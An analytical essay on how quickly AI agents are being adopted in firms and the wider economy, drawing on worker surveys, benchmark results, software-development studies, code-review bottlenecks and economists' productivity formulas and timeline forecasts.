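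Epoch AI's worker survey, in which one in five workers reported delegating a task to AI, is a better guide because it asked about specific tasks rather than about agents in general. Both figures could be accurate, since a company counts as an adopter even if only one team is running a pilot project. But the company figure would suggest that agents are already past the midpoint of their S-curve in large companies, while the worker figure would suggest that they are near the beginning.

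### Faster access, lighter use

AI has clearly shortened the part of the lag spent getting the technology. A worker needs no new equipment to try it, and often no permission. Bonney and colleagues found workers using generative AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. The same stage took decades for electric motors and hybrid corn.

Evidence that people use generative AI more heavily once they have it is much weaker. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, weekly users grew from 28.2% to 39.2% of workers, while the share of all work hours in which people used generative AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to FRED Blog. If weekly users work average hours and account for all the assisted time, dividing the share of hours by the share of users shows that AI assisted 14.5% of their hours at the start and 16.1% at the end, a rise from 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week.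 About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from more people using AI, and a quarter from people using it more.

The time saved per user did not grow, even though models improved greatly over the period. Workers reported savings of 1.6% of all hours at the start and 2.2% at the end, both of which come to about two and a quarter hours per weekly user.

New users may have lowered the average, hiding some of the growth among existing users. If the 11% of workers who started using AI during the period used it in only 10% of their hours, the original users must have gone from 14.5% of their hours to about 18%. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that workers who used it for some tasks were more likely to start using it for others. They suggest that learning the tool takes a one-time effort,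 after which people find more uses for it. If so, use would deepen as the average user gains experience. But eager people may also have started earlier, and they would use it more in any case.

Companies have reorganized even less than workers have changed their habits. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organization had brought in AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for using it. In May, among employees whose organizations had AI, 65% said it had helped their productivity, and 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The 14% probably understates the change because it leaves out people who agreed less strongly. Still, the gap between the 65% and the 14% resembles what happened in early electric factories, where the motor replaced the engine and everything else stayed in place.

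Workers who use AI on the job most often told the Census Bureau that they used it to search for information, write, generate ideas or summarize, all of which fit into one person's existing job. Far fewer used it to manage logistics or supply chains, which involves many people and systems at once. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found much the same when they surveyed executives at typical American firms.

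### A technology that can help install itself

The strongest reason to discount this history is that AI agents can do some of the work of their own adoption, which no earlier technology could. Agents can already write the code that connects them to a firm's systems, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory and hybrid seed could not breed a variety for Alabama. One reader of the Epoch AI article made a similar objection, that electrification and language models should not share a chart because one is about hardware and the other is software.

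Some causes of earlier delays clearly don't apply to AI. It runs on computers and networks that firms already have, so nobody has to wire each office. Improved versions also spread faster than better corn hybrids, which reached growers one region and one season at a time. Epoch AI found that paying developers shift nearly all their use of Anthropic's models to the newest one within two months.

But replacing one model with another is quick because nothing else changes, as with the factory that swapped its steam engine for a large motor. The slow part of electrification was replacing buildings that still worked, and AI has an advantage there because software is replaced sooner than buildings. Suppose factories last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners modernize only when they have to rebuild. Then half are modern after 20 years. If agents had to wait for firms to replace business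 software that lasts ten years, half the firms would be ready after five. Agents that rewrite old software could shorten that further. But contracts, professional rules and divisions of responsibility don't wear out on a schedule, and an agent can't replace them by itself.

Generative AI spread at work only about as fast as the PC had, which gives less support to those who expect very fast adoption. A company in the 1980s had to buy each PC, often for thousands of dollars, and train someone to use it, whereas a worker in 2023 could open a chat assistant in a web browser for free. This suggests that price and installation were not the main limits at work, and that workers needed time to find uses for generative AI, or needed better models.

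Nearly all of this record is about chat assistants, which act only when a person prompts them. Agents that can finish a day-long task are about a year old, and a few quarters of data aren't enough to tell how fast they will spread. Tracking the people and firms that start using agents now would give better evidence. Early users of generative AI went from about six hours of assisted work a week to slightly more in nearly two years. If agents do much of their own installation, new users should hand over a much larger share of their work within months, without first spending years learning how.

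## What agents already at work in firms show

Adoption surveys can't yet show how much work firms will hand over to agents. Some firms, mostly in software, have used agents heavily for a year or more. Their records are better evidence because researchers can use them to trace an agent's success on a task through to a finished product.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole projects, while most benchmarks test single tasks. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, and most are freelance jobs that a client had already paid a person to do. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

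The researchers bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. An agent gets the brief and the files, and it passes if at least two of three evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time.

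In October 2025, the best of six agents produced work that passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One common failure was a video that ran for a few seconds instead of several minutes. The projects the best agent completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

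Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% by November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

An agent that fails on most projects can still be worth trying. Suppose a client lets an agent attempt each project and hires a freelancer for $200 if the result is no good. Each attempt costs $10, plus $20 for half an hour of checking at $40 an hour. Compared with hiring a freelancer from the start, the client loses an average of $25 per project at a success rate of 2.5% and saves about $53 at 41.3%. The client breaks even at 15%, a rate agents passed at some point in those 13 months.

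This calculation assumes that the client can recognize bad work in half an hour. The evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with the freelancer's version, which a client would not have.

The index also leaves out work that freelancers do besides the project itself. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. The freelancer who had done each job also supplied the brief, so it contained everything needed to finish. Freelancers normally have to find the client, agree on a price, work out what a vague request means and make revisions. If that took three hours on top of the median project's 11.5 hours, an agent that did the project perfectly would still leave the freelancer with a fifth of the work.

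The index also understates what agents can do because a project that an agent gets 90% right counts as a failure, even if a freelancer could fix the rest in an hour.

### From code to released software

Software is the easiest field in which to follow work from task to product, because developers record each step. A developer saves changes as a commit, then proposes one or more commits to colleagues as a pull request. Once someone approves it, the team merges it into the project. The team periodically packages the project as a release that people can install.

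*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools belong to three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

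The table gives each measure as a multiple of its level before adoption. The middle column comes from a weak-link model that the researchers fitted to the autocomplete results.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Model's fit to autocomplete | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3× | (starting point) | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.5× | 1.5× | 3.9× |
| Commits | 1.4× | 1.3× | 2.8× |
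| Pull requests | 1.1× | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. These figures slightly overstate the gap, because the last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers and its figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish releases. If those agents are left out of the commit figure too, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times as much as releases.

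In the model, each step combines the output of the step before with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and people put in the same effort as before, the next step's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The weight on the earlier step's output is 0.75, and the exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. That elasticity is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, although it comes from quite different evidence. The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to match the autocomplete figures, so the good fit is not a test of the model.

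Applying the formula to each step in turn shows that releases would rise by only about 9% even if AI wrote unlimited amounts of code. That limit is slightly below the 10% rise that the researchers measured for autocomplete. But agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice the limit, probably because they also help with later steps, for example by explaining a change to the person who has to approve it. The formula also assumes that people don't use the time they save on coding for the later steps. If they did, the limit would be higher.

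After software is released, people still have to use it. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's Android store didn't rise either.

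Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have no more time for apps. Better agents could fix the first problem but not the second. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a new program may have a user waiting for it.

### A company that asked for twice as much

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one such company, a mid-sized seller of business software. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

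The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the doubling reached all developers at the same time in early 2026, so the researchers can't say how much of it came from AI. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

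The gains were uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though people who were already productive may also use AI more. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, which was too little to distinguish from zero. This fits the view that agents struggle with knowledge specific to a firm, since older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. The newer projects also used more modern programming tools, which may explain some of the difference.

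The company's spending on its main AI tool grew about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. That is still about $19 per pull request, much less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. Spending rose even though the price of a given level of AI performance was falling fast, because developers used so much more.

The two software studies differ on why gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained much more after a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, as one would expect if the agent's limited abilities had been holding gains back. In the study by He and colleagues, AI users gained no more than non-users after the same release. Their gains grew as they used the tools more, as one would expect if people need time to adapt. Neither result is strong. The data from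 He and colleagues include only 36 developers who still worked without AI after the last model release they cover, and don't show which model anyone was using.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into the same shortage of non-users. In its 2025 experiment, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. When METR repeated the experiment, the results were unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

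### Where review became the limit

At the company that doubled its output, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The next table shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had handled before.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
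| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The average reviewer was therefore carefully reviewing about as much code as before, and approving or skipping the rest. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

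Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. This is encouraging but doesn't show that quality held up, because teams reverse only the mistakes they find, and a security hole or a badly organized program might cause no trouble for years.

These results are more consistent than the headline numbers suggest. Pull requests rose 2.1-fold at this company and 2.5-fold in the GitHub data. The study by He and colleagues doesn't track releases, but Demirer and colleagues do, and they find that most of the gain has disappeared by that stage. The company could therefore have doubled its pull requests and still released little more software.

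*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that each person there produces eight times as much code as before. These figures measure writing code, an early stage of software development, where even a 17-fold increase came with only 1.3 times as many releases. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then review it.

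Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how much time people spent on those changes. If the other 12% took no human time and the 88% took as long as before, developers would be only 1.14 times faster. If the 88% instead took a quarter as long, developers would be 4.5 times faster.

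Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the report because he has an interest in describing his models as useful, though he may have had newer models in mind.

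### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the whole economy to run into the problem those code reviewers have. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI learns more, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They predict that checking, not intelligence, will limit growth.

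They sort work into four zones according to these costs. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: code with thorough tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a long analysis whose errors would surface years later |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: drawing blood | Pure Tacit Zone: calming a confused patient |

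The dangerous zone is the one where agents are cheap and checking is expensive. A simple version of the cost condition shows why. By the break-even rule, using an agent and checking its work makes sense if the two together cost less than a person. But the firm will be tempted to skip the checking if

cost of checking > the part of the expected damage that the firm itself would pay for

An agent does the earlier $20 task for $1. Suppose that one task in 50 goes wrong and does $500 of damage, an average of $10 per task, and that $4 of checking per task would catch any error. A firm that pays for all the damage will check, since $4 is less than $10. If customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, the firm's own share is $1 per task, so it saves $3 by not checking, while customers lose $9 on average. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse", and they want liability rules that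 make firms pay for it.

The argument implies that a shortage of checking may not slow adoption at all, because firms may use agents without checking them. Adoption would then look fast while errors build up unnoticed. In weak-link models, by contrast, the scarce task holds back output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests for open-source AI software from 224 organizations to see how many got a formal review by someone other than their author. The rate stayed near 80% for pull requests without traces of AI but fell below 30% for people who run whole fleets of agents. Some of the gap comes from who these people are and what they work on, since only about half their pull requests got reviews in early 2024, before such agents existed.

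Catalini and colleagues also warn that firms may run short of people who can check agents' work. Senior staff learned to spot mistakes by doing routine work when they were junior. If agents do that work, fewer people will gain the experience. This is plausible, but nobody will know how serious the problem is until today's junior staff would normally have become senior. Firms could train people to check in other ways, such as having them look for errors planted in an agent's work.

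The theory explains early adoption rather well. The first AI products to spread widely were chat assistants, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, and users can judge the results of all three in seconds.

### Whether AI can do the checking

Checking is also a task that agents can take over. At the company that doubled its output, AI was reviewing 84% of pull requests by April 2026, and the company began approving some automatically.

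Catalini and colleagues object that AI reviewers share the blind spots of the AI whose work they check. How much this matters depends on how closely the reviewer's errors are related to the agent's. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 4% of its changes. A reviewer that misses one in five mistakes of any kind would let mistakes through in 0.8% of changes. A reviewer with the agent's weaknesses might miss four in five, letting mistakes through in 3.2% of changes. The firm would have paid for a review that caught few mistakes, and might also have stopped its own staff from checking the changes.

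A firm can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from another AI company, or a check that doesn't depend on judgment, such as running a program's tests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how much difference this makes, treating a task as a long series of decisions. In the model, a person has to tell the agent about the unusual decisions, check the results and correct the errors, and each of these takes time in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the time per decision, but a task twice as large still takes a person twice as long.

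Agents' work needs checking because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of success above 80% between checks, a person must check the work every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if the agent is right 99.9% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore cuts the number of checks about tenfold, but a task ten times as long would then need about as many checks as the original.

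Automatic tests or formal proofs let an agent find and fix its own mistakes. Liang accepts that they could reduce human checking time to a fixed amount, whatever the size of the task. People would still need to spend time telling the agent what to do. A test can show that a new checkout page works, but not that customers wanted one. The flat use of new apps may be an example of this, since developers can now build many more apps than people have asked for.

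Liang's result follows almost directly from the assumptions, as the paper says. The most doubtful assumption is that agents learn nothing during a task. If an agent needed to ask about each kind of unusual decision only once, human time would grow much more slowly than the task. Patel thinks agents lack this kind of learning on the job.

The reply that AI can check its own work seems right for part of the economy. Google says AI agents and developers completed a complex code migration, a move of existing software to a new system, six times faster than the year before. Such a job is easy to check because the new version should do what the old one did. Marketing plans and hiring decisions have no such test, so a firm that saw its programmers quickly hand work to agents could easily expect too much from its other departments.

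### Profits and failed pilots

Firms outside software have published much less about what agents do for them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher a share than before. That figure counts even gains of a fraction of a percent and relies on managers' own estimates.

AI may be saving time at most companies despite the low share. Consider a company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million, half of which is payroll. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours, as American workers report on average, the time is worth about $1 million a year, or a tenth of the company's profit. But profit rises only if the company employs fewer people, sells more or charges more. If everyone keeps their job and uses the time to leave earlier or improve their slides, the accounts don't change.

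Some managers require employees to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt the tools. The experience of the company that doubled its output suggests that such orders can get people started, but most of the gain comes only after months of use.

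The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

The 95% refers to organizations, most of which never ran a pilot. Of the organizations, 60% had considered a specialized AI tool built for their own work, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully, which is a quarter of those that ran a pilot. About 40% of organizations reported successful use of general tools such as ChatGPT.

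The report also defined success strictly, requiring users or executives to describe a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not have counted. The sample was small too. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them, and one more success would have raised the figure by about two percentage points.

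The research took place in the first half of 2025, before agents could finish day-long tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to what a pilot would achieve now. Even at the time, one success in four was not unusual for business software. Svanberg and colleagues cited a low success rate for selling it to large companies.

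## Turning the evidence into a forecast of agent deployment

Benchmarks, surveys and company records each cover one stage between an agent being able to do a task and a firm no longer paying a person to do it. A forecast has to combine the stages. Economists have usually multiplied the estimates for each stage, and they have reached very different answers with the same formula.

### One formula, two answers

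The best-known calculation is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving on one activity raises economy-wide productivity by the saving times the activity's share of GDP. For example, if an activity is worth 5% of GDP and firms cut its cost by 20%, productivity rises by 1%.

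Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, wrote the calculation as four terms and put in their own numbers:

productivity gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth doing with AI × labor cost saved × labor's share of the value of exposed tasks

| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Share worth doing with AI | 0.23 | 0.50 |
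| Labor cost saved | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labor's share | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Aghion and Bunel raised three inputs by factors of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5. None of these changes looks extreme, but together they make the estimate almost ten times as large.

Aghion and Bunel had a reason for each change. Acemoglu's exposure figure covers tasks that language models could speed up, while theirs comes from a study that starts from the abilities a job requires. Acemoglu took his 23% from the computer-vision study by Svanberg and colleagues and held it constant for a decade, whereas Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about half. For labor savings, they used experiments with programmers (56%), professionals doing writing tasks (40%) and customer-service staff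 (14% in the first month and at least 25% later). Acemoglu left out the programmers because their task was so narrow, and his 27% equals the average of 40% and 14%.

Both calculations estimate the share of language tasks worth automating by multiplying the exposure figure for language models by the profitable share for vision systems that each firm builds for itself. This works only if the two kinds of system cost a firm about the same, and they probably don't, since firms rent language models instead of building them.

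Both sums leave out residual tasks, so these tasks neither add to the gain nor reduce the gain from the tasks around them. In weak-link models, residual tasks do reduce that gain, at least once the savings elsewhere become large, and Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The first two imply that AI would affect 4.6% of GDP within ten years, but by mid-2026 American workers were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their hours. They said it saved them 2.2% of all hours. If all that time became output, it would raise productivity by about 1.25% at Acemoglu's labor share of 0.57, nearly twice the 0.7% he forecast for the decade. The savings are self-reported and some of the time surely doesn't become output, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes 0.7% hard to defend as a forecast for the mid-2030s.

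Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that doesn't rely on a list of tasks. If AI raises growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches the American computer boom around 2000, it adds 0.8. Electricity took about thirty years to pay off, so they counted from the 1990s, when researchers turned to machine learning, and expected the gains within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would move the gains to the 2050s.

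Their calculations leave out any help AI gives to research, which could raise growth for much longer. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu more harshly on the same grounds, arguing that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the channels that matter most.

### Newer sums

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. That rule is awkward for studying the last mile because it separates a job with 49% of its activities within AI's reach from one with 51%, although people would have almost the same amount left to do in both.

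Anthropic built its estimate from records of how people use Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), a post comparing the two methods, gives Anthropic's range as 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. At 1.8 points, productivity would be about 20% higher after ten years, compared with 0.7% in Acemoglu's estimate.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, explained the upper figure at Harvard in September 2026, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report on the event. The figure rests on Claude's own estimates of how long the tasks in its conversation records would take with and without AI. The 1.8 points would follow if the estimated savings spread through the whole economy over the next decade, so the figure assumes the deployment that a forecast of agents has to explain. McCrory also said that firms must first make expensive changes, such as reorganizing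 their data so that a model can use it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who also spoke at the event, added that the parts of the economy AI can't automate might limit the total.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's economists, presents three paths for the United States to 2030 instead of a single forecast. The table combines the task shares in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) with GDP gains calculated from the figures in Brown's chart.

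| Scenario | Share of all tasks that AI does by 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8% higher |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, far faster than in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that workers as a group still earn about as much as they would have without AI, because labor gets 45% of an economy a third larger instead of 60% of the smaller one.

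This model includes a delay that Acemoglu's formula leaves out, because displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. But Tabarrok lists the speed at which firms adopt AI among the assumptions that readers can change in an online version of the model, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* invites readers to enter their own predictions of what AI will be able to do. So the scenarios are better at showing how a given amount of deployment would affect wages and growth than at forecasting deployment.

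### Automation that investment pays for

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the pace of automation from investment, whereas Acemoglu's formula takes that pace as an input. The model connects one part relating computing power to AI development, another relating AI development to the automation of tasks, and a model of economic growth in which investment responds to its returns. Automation raises output, and some of that output buys more computing power, which leads to better AI and more automation.

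Adjustment costs, which in growth models are the extra cost of expanding quickly, slow this loop. Suppose the extra cost of building data centers equals the square of the number built in a year. Building ten in one year then adds 100 units of cost, while building five a year for two years adds 25 + 25 = 50. Investors therefore spread construction out even when they are sure it will be profitable.

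In a model of this kind, a task stays unautomated because it needs more computing power than anyone has bought yet, so the last mile ends once investment is large enough. That fits tasks that agents do badly today but might do well after more training. It poorly describes a hospital whose doctors must sign prescriptions, or a firm that spends a year agreeing on who may approve refunds. Adjustment costs on investment slow the construction of data centers, but delays inside a customer's business would need a separate term.

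### Forecasts of what AI can do

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's abilities. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

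These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explains that its dates show what would happen if AI companies went as fast as technically possible. In the update's simple version of the method, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1× was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace those programmers once the speed-up reached 20×. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

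That calculation doesn't include banks, hospitals or suppliers' invoices. An AI company is also probably the easiest place to deploy agents, because its staff understand the models, much of its product is code that a program can test, and it doesn't have to buy from an outside vendor.

The method assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI reaches the last task at a definite date. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would never reach it, and people would always do some coding tasks better, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. In Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation through data, by contrast, the remaining tail shrinks more and more slowly.

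The August forecasts take customers into account in only one place, where the group uses revenue as an alternative to coding speed. It compared a leading AI company's revenue with its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. This treats revenue as a result of ability alone, and the group notes that the fit leaves out other influences. If models stopped improving, the fitted curve would predict no further growth, whereas someone who believes in slow diffusion would expect revenue to keep rising for years as firms learned to use the models they had.

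Leading labs also now earn more than the group's *AI 2027* scenario predicted for this date, according to a comment by one of its authors on the newsletter *Second Thoughts*. The newsletter reported that AI research had sped up only 17% as much as predicted. Customers may therefore be finding uses for AI faster than the forecasters expected, even though AI has helped with research less than they expected. But the revenue figures don't separate agents from chat assistants, and the newsletter's research figure is older than the METR estimate.

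In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, distinguishes obstacles that slow AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the first kind.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that even at the end of 2029, AI might still fail at booking a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone, because it requires long experience in the real world.

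When they wrote this, three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the group sees a substantial chance of something similar before 2028. If the new forecast is right, the period that both sides expect to be gradual could end within about a year.

### Four factors

A simple forecast can keep ability and deployment apart. Take cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do, and ask what share of it agents will be doing in 2030:

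share of work done by agents = share within their ability × share of that where they are cheaper all in × share of firms adopting × intensity of use

"Cheaper all in" means cheaper under the break-even rule, which includes costs beyond the agent's fee. The share of firms adopting needs to be weighted by how much work each firm has, so that a large bank counts for more than a café. Intensity of use is the share of the worthwhile work that an adopting firm hands to agents.

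With invented numbers, the result is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Out of every 100 hours of cognitive work, agents could do 60, and they would be cheaper than people for 30 of those. Firms that have adopted agents account for 12 of the 30, and they hand 6 of those 12 hours to agents.

The next table gives the inputs that a supporter of each position might choose. These numbers are invented too.

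| Position | Within ability | Cheaper all in | Firms adopting | Intensity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left to people set the pace | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Costs and reorganization set the pace | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Agents spread fast once good enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 52% |

Someone who thinks weak links limit automation can expect nearly every firm to use agents, as nearly every firm uses computers, and still expect much of the work to be beyond agents' abilities. Someone who stresses costs accepts that agents are capable but doubts the other three numbers.

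The share of work where agents are cheaper changes the forecast most, because its value differs by a factor of three across the three positions. With the other inputs as in the first example, raising this share from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the forecast from 3.6% to 10.8%. Raising ability from 0.4 to 0.9 raises it from 4% to 9%. Adoption and intensity each vary by a factor of two.

This ranking depends on which forecasts are compared. The most bullish forecast is 13.5 times the cost-based one, but ability explains almost none of that gap because their ability inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. Better benchmark scores would therefore do little to settle that disagreement. The bullish forecast is only about 3.4 times the weak-link one, and most of that gap comes from ability, so better agents would bring those two positions closer together.

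In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, close to the 52% in the table. That is also nearly a third of all tasks, so cognitive work must be roughly two-thirds of the total. The modest scenario then corresponds to about 6% of cognitive work and the substantial one to about 18%. The invented forecasts all fall within or very near the range of these scenarios, except the cost-based one, which is slightly lower.

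### Why the factors move together

For a single date, the multiplication is correct as long as each factor describes the same work as the one before it. Numbers from different surveys often don't meet this condition. Suppose 40% of firms have adopted agents, but those firms have 70% of the work where agents would be cheaper. The adoption factor should then be 0.7 instead of 0.4, which raises the forecast from 6% to 10.5%.

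Changing one factor and leaving the others alone causes a larger error. Consider a firm that handles 3,000 insurance claims a year. Each takes a person 40 minutes, which costs $20 at $30 an hour. An agent that charges $1 a claim can do nine of the ten steps. A person still needs 15 minutes to read the file and five minutes to do the last step, which costs $10. The firm would save $9 a claim, or $27,000 a year. If integration costs $40,000 and the firm wants its money back within a year, it won't deploy the agent.

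Then the agent becomes able to do the last step, so it can do all ten instead of nine. The saving rises to $19 a claim, or $57,000 a year, and the firm installs the agent, whose share of the firm's work on claims goes from none to all. That one step changes the agent's ability, profitability, adoption and intensity of use. This example leaves out the cost of checking, which would lower the savings both before and after the change.

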